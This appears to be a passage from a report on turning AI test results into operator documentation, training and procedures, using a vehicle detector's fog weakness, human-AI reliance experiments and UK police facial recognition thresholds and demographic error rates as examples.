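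The US Army's capabilities and limitations report, an older kind of document, comes closer to what operators need. When a deployed unit urgently needs new equipment, the Army can field it after a shortened set of tests, and Army evaluators then write this report on what the equipment can and cannot do. In the mid-2010s the report had nine parts, including a description of the equipment, the evaluators' observations, test limitations, and employment considerations, which cover how a unit should use the equipment. The evaluators could update the report after fielding. One product that went through this process was Duke, a vehicle-mounted jammer that blocks the radio signals used to set off roadside bombs. Before its first deployment, evaluators tested it against the most important threats in a representative setting.

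Two of those parts have no real equivalent in a model card. The section on test limitations describes what the testers could not try, and the employment considerations connect the findings to how the equipment is used. But the report is written mainly for the commander who receives the equipment and the official who approves its release, so a soldier may get only what the commander passes on. The format also predates most AI-enabled systems, and none of its nine parts deals specifically with the software version or the data used to develop a model.

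The organisation behind these reports, the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command, does consider soldiers' needs. In its *Army TEC Update 2019* (2023), one test centre says it produces data on capabilities and limitations "so soldiers can safely use systems". The brochure also describes a branch that tests new ways of using existing equipment and issues the results as handbooks, procedures and material for military schools. The branch had distributed more than 150,000 copies of its products since the 2002 budget year. This is evidence that testers can write for operators when that is their job, although the number of copies does not show how many soldiers read them.

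Reports also have to arrive in time. Gaydon and Barrett (2026), both leaders of the Army's test organisation, write in *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* that its final reports used to come too late to influence early decisions. Evaluators now brief emerging results within seven days of an operational event and publish a full report within 60 days. An instructor could use the early brief to warn analysts about fog almost two months sooner, but would need to mark the figures as provisional.

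Gaydon and Barrett also describe the Army's safety releases, which permit soldiers to handle equipment during tests and experiments. Each release lists the hazard, its consequences, ways to reduce it and the remaining risk, so that commanders can see them. The same four items can describe a limit of an AI-enabled system. For the detector, the hazard is that it misses a third of vehicles in dense fog, and a possible consequence is that a convoy drives towards a vehicle nobody reported. Analysts can reduce the risk by searching the video by eye. Some risk remains because people also miss vehicles in fog, and a careful tester would measure how many.

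Civilian users may receive instructions for use, which the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. These are the only documents discussed here that the law directs to the organisation using the system and, through it, to the people who oversee the system.

| Document | Main readers | What an analyst would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers and testers | The behaviour of the whole system, and what to do about a weakness |
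| Data card | Developers and testers | Test results |
| Evaluation card | Testers | An explanation in everyday words |
| System card | Teams that build, buy and assure systems | A short account of limits to use at the screen |
| Capabilities and limitations report | Commanders and officials who approve equipment | Details of the software version and the model's data |
| Instructions for use | User organisations and their overseers | Often, a list of untested conditions |

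### Whether readers understand them

Few studies have examined whether people read and understand these documents, and few of those concern operators. Crisan and colleagues ran the most relevant one, with 30 participants in two groups. They first interviewed ten specialists in AI, language technology and ethics, only six of whom already knew about model cards. Each specialist thought aloud while reading a standard card, a report on a model's robustness and a design for an interactive card. The researchers then interviewed analysts who used AI models at work but were not experts in them.

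The specialists thought the standard card could be hard for lay readers to understand. One compared it to a summary of an academic paper. Another thought it excellent for an engineer but was unsure that it met a client's needs, and expected terms such as precision and recall to confuse people without a technical background. Definitions alone might not help, since one participant wanted an explanation of why a figure mattered and another wanted the card to highlight what to look at. Based on both groups, Crisan and colleagues concluded that language, visual cues and warnings can make the documents more accessible to non-experts, as can letting people try a model on their own examples.

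The interviews show what people found difficult, but not how often readers would misuse the model. The specialists were also partly guessing about other people's difficulties. Still, if AI specialists expect office analysts to struggle with the word "recall", there is little reason to show it to a drone analyst finishing a night shift.

*What's documented in AI?* describes an experiment in which researchers added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. Better documentation may attract users, but more downloads do not show that those users understood the model's limits. People who choose a model are also in a different position from operators who are given one.

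An organisation has good reason to test its statement of the system's limits before relying on it. Operational testers, who already assess users' instructions, could give the statement to ordinary analysts, show them 20 new clips and ask in which ones they would trust the system if it flagged nothing. If many analysts would trust it in dense fog, the wording would need to change. If they could not tell dense fog from light fog, the problem would be the category itself.

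### A statement of limits for the detector

A statement for the detector can use counts instead of technical terms, since "one vehicle in three" is easier to apply than "67 per cent recall". Rounding loses little here, because the interval for fog allows for anything between a quarter and just over two fifths of vehicles missed. The statement should name the software version, because the evidence may expire when the software changes. It should also describe each condition by what an analyst can see. The detector's results would fit into six lines:

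These limits apply to version 2 of the detector, on daytime video only. In clear weather, it finds about 97 of every 100 vehicles. In rain, it found all 60 vehicles in the test, but it could still miss up to 1 in 20. In dense fog, when the edges of the road are barely visible, it misses about one vehicle in three, so an unflagged road may not be clear. In clear weather, about 19 flags in 20 are right if half the scenes contain a vehicle, but about 7 in 10 are wrong if only one scene in 50 does. Nobody has tested the detector in light fog, in dust or at night, and it has had too few tests in snow. Nobody has measured false alarms in rain, snow or fog. Where any of these gaps applies, operators should not assume that a flag is right or that an unflagged road is clear, and they should report what they find.

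## Teaching operators where the system fails

An analyst who has read the detector's six-line statement of limits still has to apply it at the screen. The analyst has to recognise dense fog, remember that a missing flag there is only weak evidence that nothing is present, and act on this within seconds. Instructors can prepare analysts with practice on recorded clips. Experiments since 2019 give some guidance on how to run this training, though most used volunteers from online work sites, and several lessons that looked sensible made no measurable difference.

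### An operator's mental model of errors

People use simplified internal pictures of things to predict how those things will behave. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) and much other research call these pictures mental models. An operator uses a mental model of a system's errors to judge when its output is likely to be wrong.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) made this idea precise enough to test by defining two functions. The system's error boundary marks each case "true" if the system's output is correct and "false" if it is not. The operator's mental model marks a case "true" if the operator trusts the system with it. If the mental model marks a case "true" but the error boundary marks it "false", the operator will over-rely on the system. The reverse mismatch produces under-reliance.

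In one experiment, online workers on a simulated assembly line had to decide whether each object was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The worker could accept it or press a button that computed the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. Each version of the task had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter.

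Most workers improved with practice. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to settle on the right rule. The first rule was too narrow, but distrusting every small object would have meant rejecting good advice.

Bansal and colleagues then varied how Marvin failed. Workers earned more when one phrase described all the errors, such as "red squares", than when it took two, such as "red squares and small circles". They earned less when each object had more visible features, because an error then had more possible explanations. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how useful they are to the people who work with them.

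Workers also learned better when Marvin's failures were consistent. If Marvin failed on most red squares and on nothing else, nearly all workers eventually chose well. In a version where it failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the rest, only about half of the workers' choices were the better ones, and the workers hardly improved. Accepting Marvin's advice on objects that did not fit the rule would still have earned them an average of 1 cent each time.

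The vehicle detector's errors resemble this last version. It misses a third of vehicles in dense fog but also 3 per cent in clear weather. It has about a 30 per cent chance of finding all of the first three vehicles an analyst encounters in dense fog, which would suggest that fog doesn't affect it. Marvin's players also learned the right answer after every round, whereas an analyst may never find out what was on the road. Analysts would therefore learn the pattern slowly from experience, so there is a good case for teaching it directly.

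### From test data to lessons

The testers found the fog weakness easily because they had recorded the weather. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a method for finding less obvious weaknesses. They tried it on a task much like the analyst's: deciding whether a blurred photograph taken from a car showed a traffic light.

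For each case, the method needs the correct answer, the system's output, the answer a person gives unaided, and a record of whether people with access to the system relied on it. For the traffic lights, 25 volunteers supplied the human answers. Ordinary test data don't include human answers or records of reliance, so a unit using this method would need some analysts to work through part of the test set both with and without the detector.

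Software then looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the system wrongly. It converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists, and searches for clusters where a single instruction, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it, would prevent the most errors:

gain = errors people make now − errors they would make if they followed the instruction

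Teaching operators about the system's worst cases may not produce the largest gains. Of 100 vehicles in dense fog, the detector misses 33. If analysts already search foggy video by eye, a lesson about fog would prevent no misses. If they rely on the detector but would miss only 20 vehicles by eye, telling them to search for themselves would prevent 13 misses. If they would miss 40 by eye, ignoring the detector would add 7 misses. They would then need to combine the detector's flags with their own search, an option that Mozannar and colleagues left for later research.

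The software also rejects groups of cases that would make poor lessons. In one set of tests, each group had to contain between 1 and 20 per cent of all cases, and the same instruction had to be right for at least 80 per cent of the cases in the group.

A language model next receives captions for 15 cases inside each group and 5 outside it, and writes a description that separates them. The software then looks for a case outside the group that fits the description and one inside that does not, and the language model revises the description to account for both. In one example, the group consisted of empty highways at night, but the first description left out the lack of traffic because the captions mentioned only cars that were present. Showing the model a busy city street at night fixed the omission.

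In the last step, the lesson, the learner answers a case from the group with the AI's output on screen and finds out whether their own answer and the AI's were right. The learner then sees the description of the group, the recommended action, the accuracy of people and of the AI on such cases, and a gallery of similar images. After going through all the groups, learners repeat the ones they got wrong.

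The automatically found groups may be useful, but a tester should confirm each one on new cases before an instructor teaches it. Mozannar and colleagues checked the search on artificial data in which they had planted the groups themselves. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the planted groups and 0 means no better than chance, their method scored 0.02 for the driving images and 0.17 or less on two other data sets.

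### What the lessons changed

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes an experiment that taught people about the errors of language models. Participants became better at anticipating failures on questions from ten subjects but worse on questions from four. The paper suggests that some descriptions of failures were harder to apply than others. A lesson can therefore make learners worse at anticipating failures if they misjudge which cases it covers.

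The traffic-light experiment had 50 volunteers in each of its main groups, and each volunteer judged 20 images:

| Condition | Correct answers | Used the "AI answer" button |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | |
| Person alone | 78.5% | |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| Person with AI, advice on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 21.4% |
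| Person with AI, lessons and advice on screen | 79.9% | 66.5% |

The on-screen advice told volunteers whether to use the AI on the image in front of them. Only those who had lessons without this advice did significantly better than those who had neither lessons nor advice. Volunteers who received the advice after the lessons used the AI's answer far more often but were no more accurate.

All the volunteers had first read a short card that gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image, which is close to a written statement of limits. The 5.4-point gain was in addition to any benefit from the card, which is a good reason to give operators practice as well as a written statement.

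The same method failed on a second task, in which volunteers answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They scored 75.0 per cent without lessons and 74.4 per cent with them. Those who received only the on-screen advice scored 69.8 per cent, although the drop could be due to chance. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already warned people about many bad answers. The model alone also scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 53 for the volunteers alone, so people had less reason to overrule it.

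Another approach is to show the warning on screen without any prior lesson. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 volunteers to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another worked with a simulated AI, and a third worked with the same AI and saw a note whenever a case was one of two types the AI often got wrong. The AI was right on 95 per cent of ordinary cases, but on only 40 per cent of one of these types and 20 per cent of the other.

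Volunteers with the notes did significantly better than those working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people already scored about 90 per cent unaided. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any task than that of volunteers who had the AI without the notes. The notes helped most clearly with woodpeckers, where the AI's wrong answers lowered people's accuracy below their unaided level and the notes raised it again.

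The review task shows how a warning can fail even when people see it at the right moment. Someone who knows that the AI confuses two woodpeckers can look again at the bird's head, but knowing that it does badly on short reviews doesn't help anyone tell whether a particular short review is fake. The AI was wrong four times in five on reviews with many exclamation marks, so volunteers who had the notes could have scored 80 per cent on these reviews by reversing its answer every time, but they did no better than people without the notes. Cabrera and colleagues recommend simple descriptions that people can act on and that cover only common or serious failures.

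In an earlier experiment, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), learners had to work out for themselves when to trust an AI. They answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a simulated AI's answers were always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Learners answered nine teaching questions, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, compared two contrasting examples, and wrote a rule for when to trust the AI. They then answered 15 more questions without feedback. The study had 150 participants in three groups of 50.

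The taught and untaught groups scored about the same, 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100. The comparison put the taught group at some disadvantage, because untaught participants could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it and taught participants could not. Only 25 of the 50 taught participants had written correct rules for when to trust the AI. Others wrote rules that were unrelated to the topic or too broad, such as trusting the AI on people in general when it was reliable only on musicians. Taught participants with correct rules scored 62.8 and the rest 53.5. Careful people may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Still, an instructor who never checks what trainees have concluded could miss that half of them have learned the wrong rules.

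### General AI literacy and system-specific training

Many organisations instead teach staff about AI in general. These courses cover what language models can do, how to write prompts and why users should check the output. They are cheaper than system-specific lessons because the same course can be used for every tool and stays valid after every update.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. The doctors, who had each received 20 hours of AI literacy training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

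Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors did not affect the three cases without them, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the harm to doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger.

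In the trial, 20 hours of general training did not prevent over-reliance. The training may still have reduced it, but every doctor had taken it, so the trial could not measure its effect. Some of the gap between the groups may also come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice, because the comparison group received six correct recommendations. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated these two effects.

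*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a related trial in which trained doctors scored 71.4 per cent with access to a language model and 42.6 per cent without it. Both groups had received AI education, so the trial measured the value of access and did not test the paper's conclusion that such education is essential. The model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. General training had not taught these doctors to get the full benefit of a tool that was usually right, just as it had not taught the doctors in the other trial to catch their tool's errors.

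Experienced professionals also follow wrong suggestions from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. Expertise can also lead people to reject correct suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors who saw an AI's suggested answer gave a wrong answer to 21 per cent of the questions the AI had got right, compared with 13 per cent for online volunteers. Results from volunteers may therefore underestimate how much under-reliance instructors will see among experienced analysts.

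Lessons about the specific system might not have helped the doctors in Pakistan. Researchers had chosen where to plant the errors, so there may have been no pattern to learn, and the doctors could catch a bad recommendation only by checking the case itself. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to help doctors make that check. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models.

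Qazi and colleagues report that doctors with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. The coloured rating is more likely to have helped, because a doctor can't use a single accuracy figure to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

These trials suggest that general and system-specific training teach different things. General AI literacy training can teach an analyst that fluent or confident output may be wrong and that checking is part of the job. Learning to look harder in dense fog takes system-specific training, because that weakness is particular to one version of one detector. Neither kind of training deals well with errors that follow no describable pattern, for which operators need a warning on the case itself or an independent check. No trial described here compared the two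 kinds of training directly, so it is unknown which helps more, or by how much.

### Better judgement or only more caution

Training that only raises or lowers analysts' trust in the detector is likely to reduce either over-reliance or under-reliance while increasing the other. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who reported high trust in an AI over-relied on it more, and people who reported low trust under-relied on it more. A frightening lecture about the detector would probably make analysts accept fewer flags of every kind, which would reduce over-reliance but also make them dismiss more correct flags.

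Average scores can hide this trade-off. If advice is right 75 per cent of the time and people accept 74 per cent of it at random, they respond appropriately, by accepting good advice or rejecting bad advice, in about 62 per cent of cases. If they accept 84 per cent, the figure rises to 67 per cent, although they have learned nothing about when the advice is wrong.

A preregistered experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) showed people progressively more detail about an AI's advice. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8 per cent with the least detail to 66.9 per cent with the most. The extra detail made people follow the advice more often but did not change how well they told good advice from bad. Since the AI was right in 75 per cent of cases, following it more often was enough to raise the score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, found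 mixed results overall and noted that explanations of an AI's advice have often increased over-reliance.

The teaching experiments offer somewhat better evidence of improved judgement. In the traffic-light study, the AI and the unaided volunteers were each right about 79 per cent of the time. Copying the AI more often at random would have left people near that figure, so their score of 82.6 per cent suggests they had learned when to copy it. The woodpecker result also suggests better judgement, because people regained accuracy where the AI was weak without losing it on ordinary cases. The Wikipedia experiment was less encouraging. Taught participants did better than untaught ones on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6), but worse on those they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). They had become better at judging when to answer themselves, but they also let the AI answer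 more often when it was wrong.

Rejecting a correct output and accepting a wrong one need not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that a health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, while one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That argument depends on a sound fallback. A drone analyst who dismisses a correct flag may have no second source, and a convoy may then drive towards the flagged vehicle. The unit has to decide how many correct flags it is willing to lose for each false one it catches.

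We do not know how long the lessons last. The experiments by Mozannar, Cabrera and their colleagues measured decisions either in the same short session as the teaching or while the warning was still on screen. An analyst who takes a course in March may not encounter dense fog until October.

There is also little sign that lessons carry over to failures people weren't taught about. In the Wikipedia experiment, two of the AI's eleven topics never appeared in the teaching questions. When participants handed the question to the AI, they scored about 51 on the taught topics and 43 on the untaught ones, but there were too few questions on untaught topics to rule out chance. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who had seen an AI do one task often failed to update their predictions about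 another.

Teaching operators about some failures might make the others more dangerous. Cabrera and colleagues concluded that people who were warned about the types of cases where the AI did poorly relied on it more in all other cases. The statistical support for this is weak, because the clear differences were with people who had no AI. If the effect is real, it helped in their experiment because the AI was right on 95 per cent of the remaining cases. But an analyst who learns that a detector fails in dense fog could also come to rely on it more in dust or darkness, where nobody has tested it.

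### A lesson plan for the detector

The armed forces have no long-proven course to copy. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala et al., 2023) reproduces a National Academies timetable that lists training to calibrate people's expectations of autonomous teammates as a research need for six to ten years ahead. A lesson plan for the detector therefore has to rest on the short experiments above, and the unit should check whether the plan works.

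The instructor begins with the six-line statement of limits and then moves to recorded clips. These should look as they do in real work, on the usual screen and at the usual speed. A workable first set has 80 clips:

| Weather | Clips with a vehicle | Clips of an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 30 (detector finds 29, misses 1) | 20 (1 false alarm) |
| Dense fog | 12 (finds 8, misses 4) | 8 |
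| Rain | 6 (finds all) | 4 |

Within each condition, the detector fails in the clips at roughly the rate testers measured. Dense fog appears more often than it would in most places, because trainees need enough examples to learn from, and the instructor should tell them it is overrepresented. The rain clips are meant to keep trainees from learning too broad a rule, such as distrusting the detector in all bad weather.

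Testers have not yet measured the detector's false alarms in fog and rain, so they would have to run it on empty roads in both conditions before the instructor could choose representative clips. Without clips of empty roads, trainees would learn to assume that there is a hidden vehicle on every foggy road.

One reason to limit the number of failures shown in training is that seeing more of them can make people less willing to use the system. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool to win 50 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

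A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents when the prize is 50 cents, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25. People who had seen a single failure bid far below the tool's value, though some may have doubted their own ability to instruct it. Overall, bids fell by 6 cents from the first tool to the second, while the value fell by 20. Watching examples evidently gave people a poor sense of the success rate, so an instructor should state the rates as well as show the clips.

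The order of the clips may matter too. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and the radiologists later followed many wrong ones. The experiment had no comparison group that saw a different order, so the early correct suggestions may not have been the reason. Mixing a miss and a false alarm into the first ten clips takes no extra work and avoids the risk.

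For each clip, the trainee marks any vehicles by eye, then looks at the detector's output and decides what to report. The instructor then reveals what was on the road. After several foggy clips, the trainee compares two views of the same road, one in clear weather and one in dense fog, and writes a rule in plain words. A good rule would be "In dense fog, there may be a vehicle even if the detector doesn't flag one." The instructor reads every rule and corrects any that are too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing. At the end, the trainee repeats any clips they got wrong.

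The instructor should also show a few clips filmed in light fog, in dust and at night, without any detector output, and ask what the trainee would assume about the detector in those conditions. The trainee should assume neither that it works nor that it fails. The more dangerous mistake is to assume that it works at night because the lesson mentioned only fog.

The exam needs new clips, or it will test memory of the old ones. It also needs more failures than the lesson, since a trainee who sees only two wrong outputs can pass by luck. Suppose it has 40 clips, the detector is wrong on half of them, and the trainee doesn't know the proportion. For each clip, the trainee first predicts whether the detector is right and then decides what to report. The prediction tests the trainee's mental model directly, as *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* recommends, and the decision shows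 whether the trainee acts on it.

The instructor should count the two kinds of error separately:

| | Accepts correct output | Rejects wrong output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee A | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 30 of 40 |
| Trainee B | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 30 of 40 |

Both trainees score 75 per cent, but they need opposite help. Trainee A accepts too much of the detector's output and should go back over its failures. Trainee B has learned to distrust the detector and needs more practice with its correct output, particularly its correct flags. Trainee B's perfect record on wrong output is weak evidence, because it covers only 20 clips.

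To find out whether the lesson adds anything, the unit can give the same exam to some analysts who have only read the statement of limits. The traffic-light experiment needed 50 people in each group to detect a gain of about five points, so a unit with eight new analysts would have to pool its results with those of other units. The instructor should also examine the same people again with new clips a month or two later to see whether the lesson has lasted.

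## Writing test findings into procedures

A procedure applies both to the well-taught analyst who may skip the search by eye at the end of a long shift and to the newcomer who may start work before taking the course. It also lets the unit decide in advance how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a miss, so that an analyst doesn't have to work this out while a convoy approaches. A supervisor can use a log to check whether an analyst searched the foggy clips before reporting the road clear, whereas nobody can inspect an analyst's mental model during a shift.

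A mistake in a procedure affects everyone who has to follow it. A wrong rule about fog can lead the whole unit to make errors that only one analyst would make after learning the wrong lesson in training. The evidence behind a rule should therefore be at least as good as the evidence behind a lesson.

### Kinds of procedure

Test findings can support at least five kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example for the detector | Finding behind it |
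|---|---|---|
| Permitted conditions | Use the detector only in daylight | Nobody has tested it at night |
| Alert threshold | Raise a flag only when the detector's score reaches a set value | Misses and false alarms at each score |
| Second check | A second analyst looks at every flagged clip before anyone reports a vehicle | The share of flags that are wrong |
| Handover to manual work | In dense fog, search all the video by eye | It misses about one vehicle in three |
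| Stop rule | Switch the detector off if it misses 3 or more of 20 known vehicles in a weekly clear-weather check | It normally misses about 3 in 100 |

The threshold in a stop rule should catch a faulty detector without often stopping a working one. A detector that is working normally and misses 3 per cent of vehicles will fail this weekly check about 2 per cent of the time, or roughly once a year. If a fault makes it as bad in clear weather as in dense fog, it will fail about 98 per cent of the time. A rule that switched the detector off after a single miss would stop a working detector almost every other week, and analysts would probably start to ignore the rule. The rule should also name the person who can switch the detector off and the evidence needed to switch it back on.

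### Setting an alert threshold

The detector gives each clip a score, and the alert threshold is the score at which it raises a flag. Suppose that the score is a true probability, so that one in five of the clips scored 0.2 contains a vehicle. For a clip with probability *p*, the analyst can act, by taking a closer look, or move on. Acting wastes effort if the road is empty, and moving on is a mistake if a vehicle is there. The average costs are:

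cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

cost of moving on = *p* × cost of a miss

Acting is worthwhile when it costs less than moving on, which is when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss counts as 9, the threshold for acting is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. Acting on 100 clips scored 0.2 causes 80 false alarms, or 80 units of harm, while ignoring them misses 20 vehicles, or 180 units. For 100 clips scored 0.05, acting causes 95 units of harm and ignoring them causes 45. At 0.1, both choices cause 90.

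A threshold of 0.1 follows from treating a miss as nine times worse than a wasted look, even though nine in ten of the weakest flags will be wrong. How harmful each error is depends on what the analyst does next. If a flag leads to a report that diverts a convoy, a false alarm might do as much harm as a miss, and the threshold would rise to 0.5. A unit may therefore need a low threshold for a closer look and a higher one for a report. No threshold on this score could justify an attack, because the score concerns only whether a vehicle is there, not who is inside.

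### Where the formula breaks down

Many systems produce scores that look like probabilities but aren't. Testers can check by collecting 1,000 clips that the detector scored at about 0.1 and counting how many contain a vehicle. Suppose they find 40 instead of 100, and a missed vehicle is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on all the clips would produce 960 false alarms, while ignoring them would miss 40 vehicles, which is as bad as 360 false alarms, so a threshold of 0.1 is too low. The testers then need to find the score at which one clip in ten contains a vehicle. They may have to repeat this for each unit, because a score that is accurate on a busy road will usually be too high on a quiet one.

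Analysts may also run out of time. Suppose 600 clips in a shift score above 0.1, but the analysts can examine only 200. They should take the 200 with the highest scores, which might raise the working threshold to 0.3. If they take clips in the order they arrive, they will examine some unlikely ones while more likely ones go unchecked. The unit should record the higher threshold as a staffing decision, so that a commander who later adds analysts knows to lower it again.

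The hardest problem is that the errors may harm different people. The formula adds up false alarms and misses as if both affected the same person. A false alarm takes a minute of an analyst's time, but it does much more harm to a driver whom soldiers stop at gunpoint. Testers can measure how often each error happens at each threshold, but they can't say how many wrongly stopped drivers are worth one missed vehicle, so someone with the authority to decide that has to do so openly.

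### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police have faced all three problems with facial recognition. Their live systems scan passers-by and compare each face with a watchlist of wanted people. If the similarity score between two faces reaches the threshold, the system alerts nearby officers. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

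In August 2021 the Metropolitan Police won government funding to test its facial recognition systems in an operational environment, according to the National Physical Laboratory (2023). The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the tests for the Met and South Wales Police. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that the forces already knew from American tests that their algorithm performed well. They wanted to know how it performed in police use.

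The main finding, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Cambridge, was that the live system had a very low false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.6 or above, with no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex. But the Met had set the threshold at 0.55 in ten trials between 2016 and 2019, according to National Technology News' *Police live facial recognition*, so the favourable result didn't apply to those trials. It does support a rule against setting the threshold below 0.6 in later use.

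South Wales Police had paused its use of facial recognition over concerns about discrimination and planned to resume after the report, according to LBC's *Police hail improved accuracy of facial recognition tech as campaigners urge ban*. Essex Police later paused its live deployments after it identified possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Both pauses had the effect of a stop rule, but a written rule would also have specified beforehand which finding forces a pause and what evidence ends it.

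Some live systems now use a threshold of 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. At that setting, 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and they led to 962 arrests. The ten false alerts amounted to 0.0003 per cent of the faces scanned, which implies about 3 million scans. Few passers-by were wrongly flagged, but ten errors are too few to show whether the system treats different groups equally. The figures also exclude wanted people who passed without an alert, and a higher threshold would increase their number.

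### Tests of the national database

Police also search for faces after a crime. An officer submits a still image of an unknown person (the probe image), and software compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns a list of possible matches, or candidates. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on this software, forces run about 25,000 such searches a month against roughly 19 million images.

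The software comes from a different supplier, Cognitec, so the 0.6 finding can't be carried over. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. The laboratory photographed 401 recruits, mostly actors and extras but also some police cadets, with several cameras, then searched for them among about 180,000 images. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in the other 3,914, where any candidate the software returned was wrong.

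With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That says little about people who are absent from the database, because without a threshold the software returns candidates for them too. The laboratory therefore measured both kinds of search at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Person in database: found | Person not in database: someone else returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
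| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The errors fell unevenly across groups:

| Person in the probe image | Someone else returned, at 0.70 | Someone else returned, at 0.80 | Right person found, at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
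| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black women had a false-match rate almost 100 times that of white women. The exact ratio is uncertain because only 60 Black women took part and the rate for white women was close to zero. The gap is not in doubt, because the laboratory's margins of error put the rate for Black women at roughly 5 to 15 per cent.

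These percentages affect how far an officer should trust a candidate. If half of the people police search for are in the database, the top candidate at a threshold of 0.70 would be right about 92 per cent of the time for a white man and about 58 per cent for a Black woman.

A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, not the person in the probe image, though the two usually belong to the same group. The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top candidate if probe images followed the pattern of arrests. At 0.70, Black women would make up about 1 per cent of the people searched for but 9 per cent of the false top candidates, and Asian men about 7 per cent and 27 per cent.

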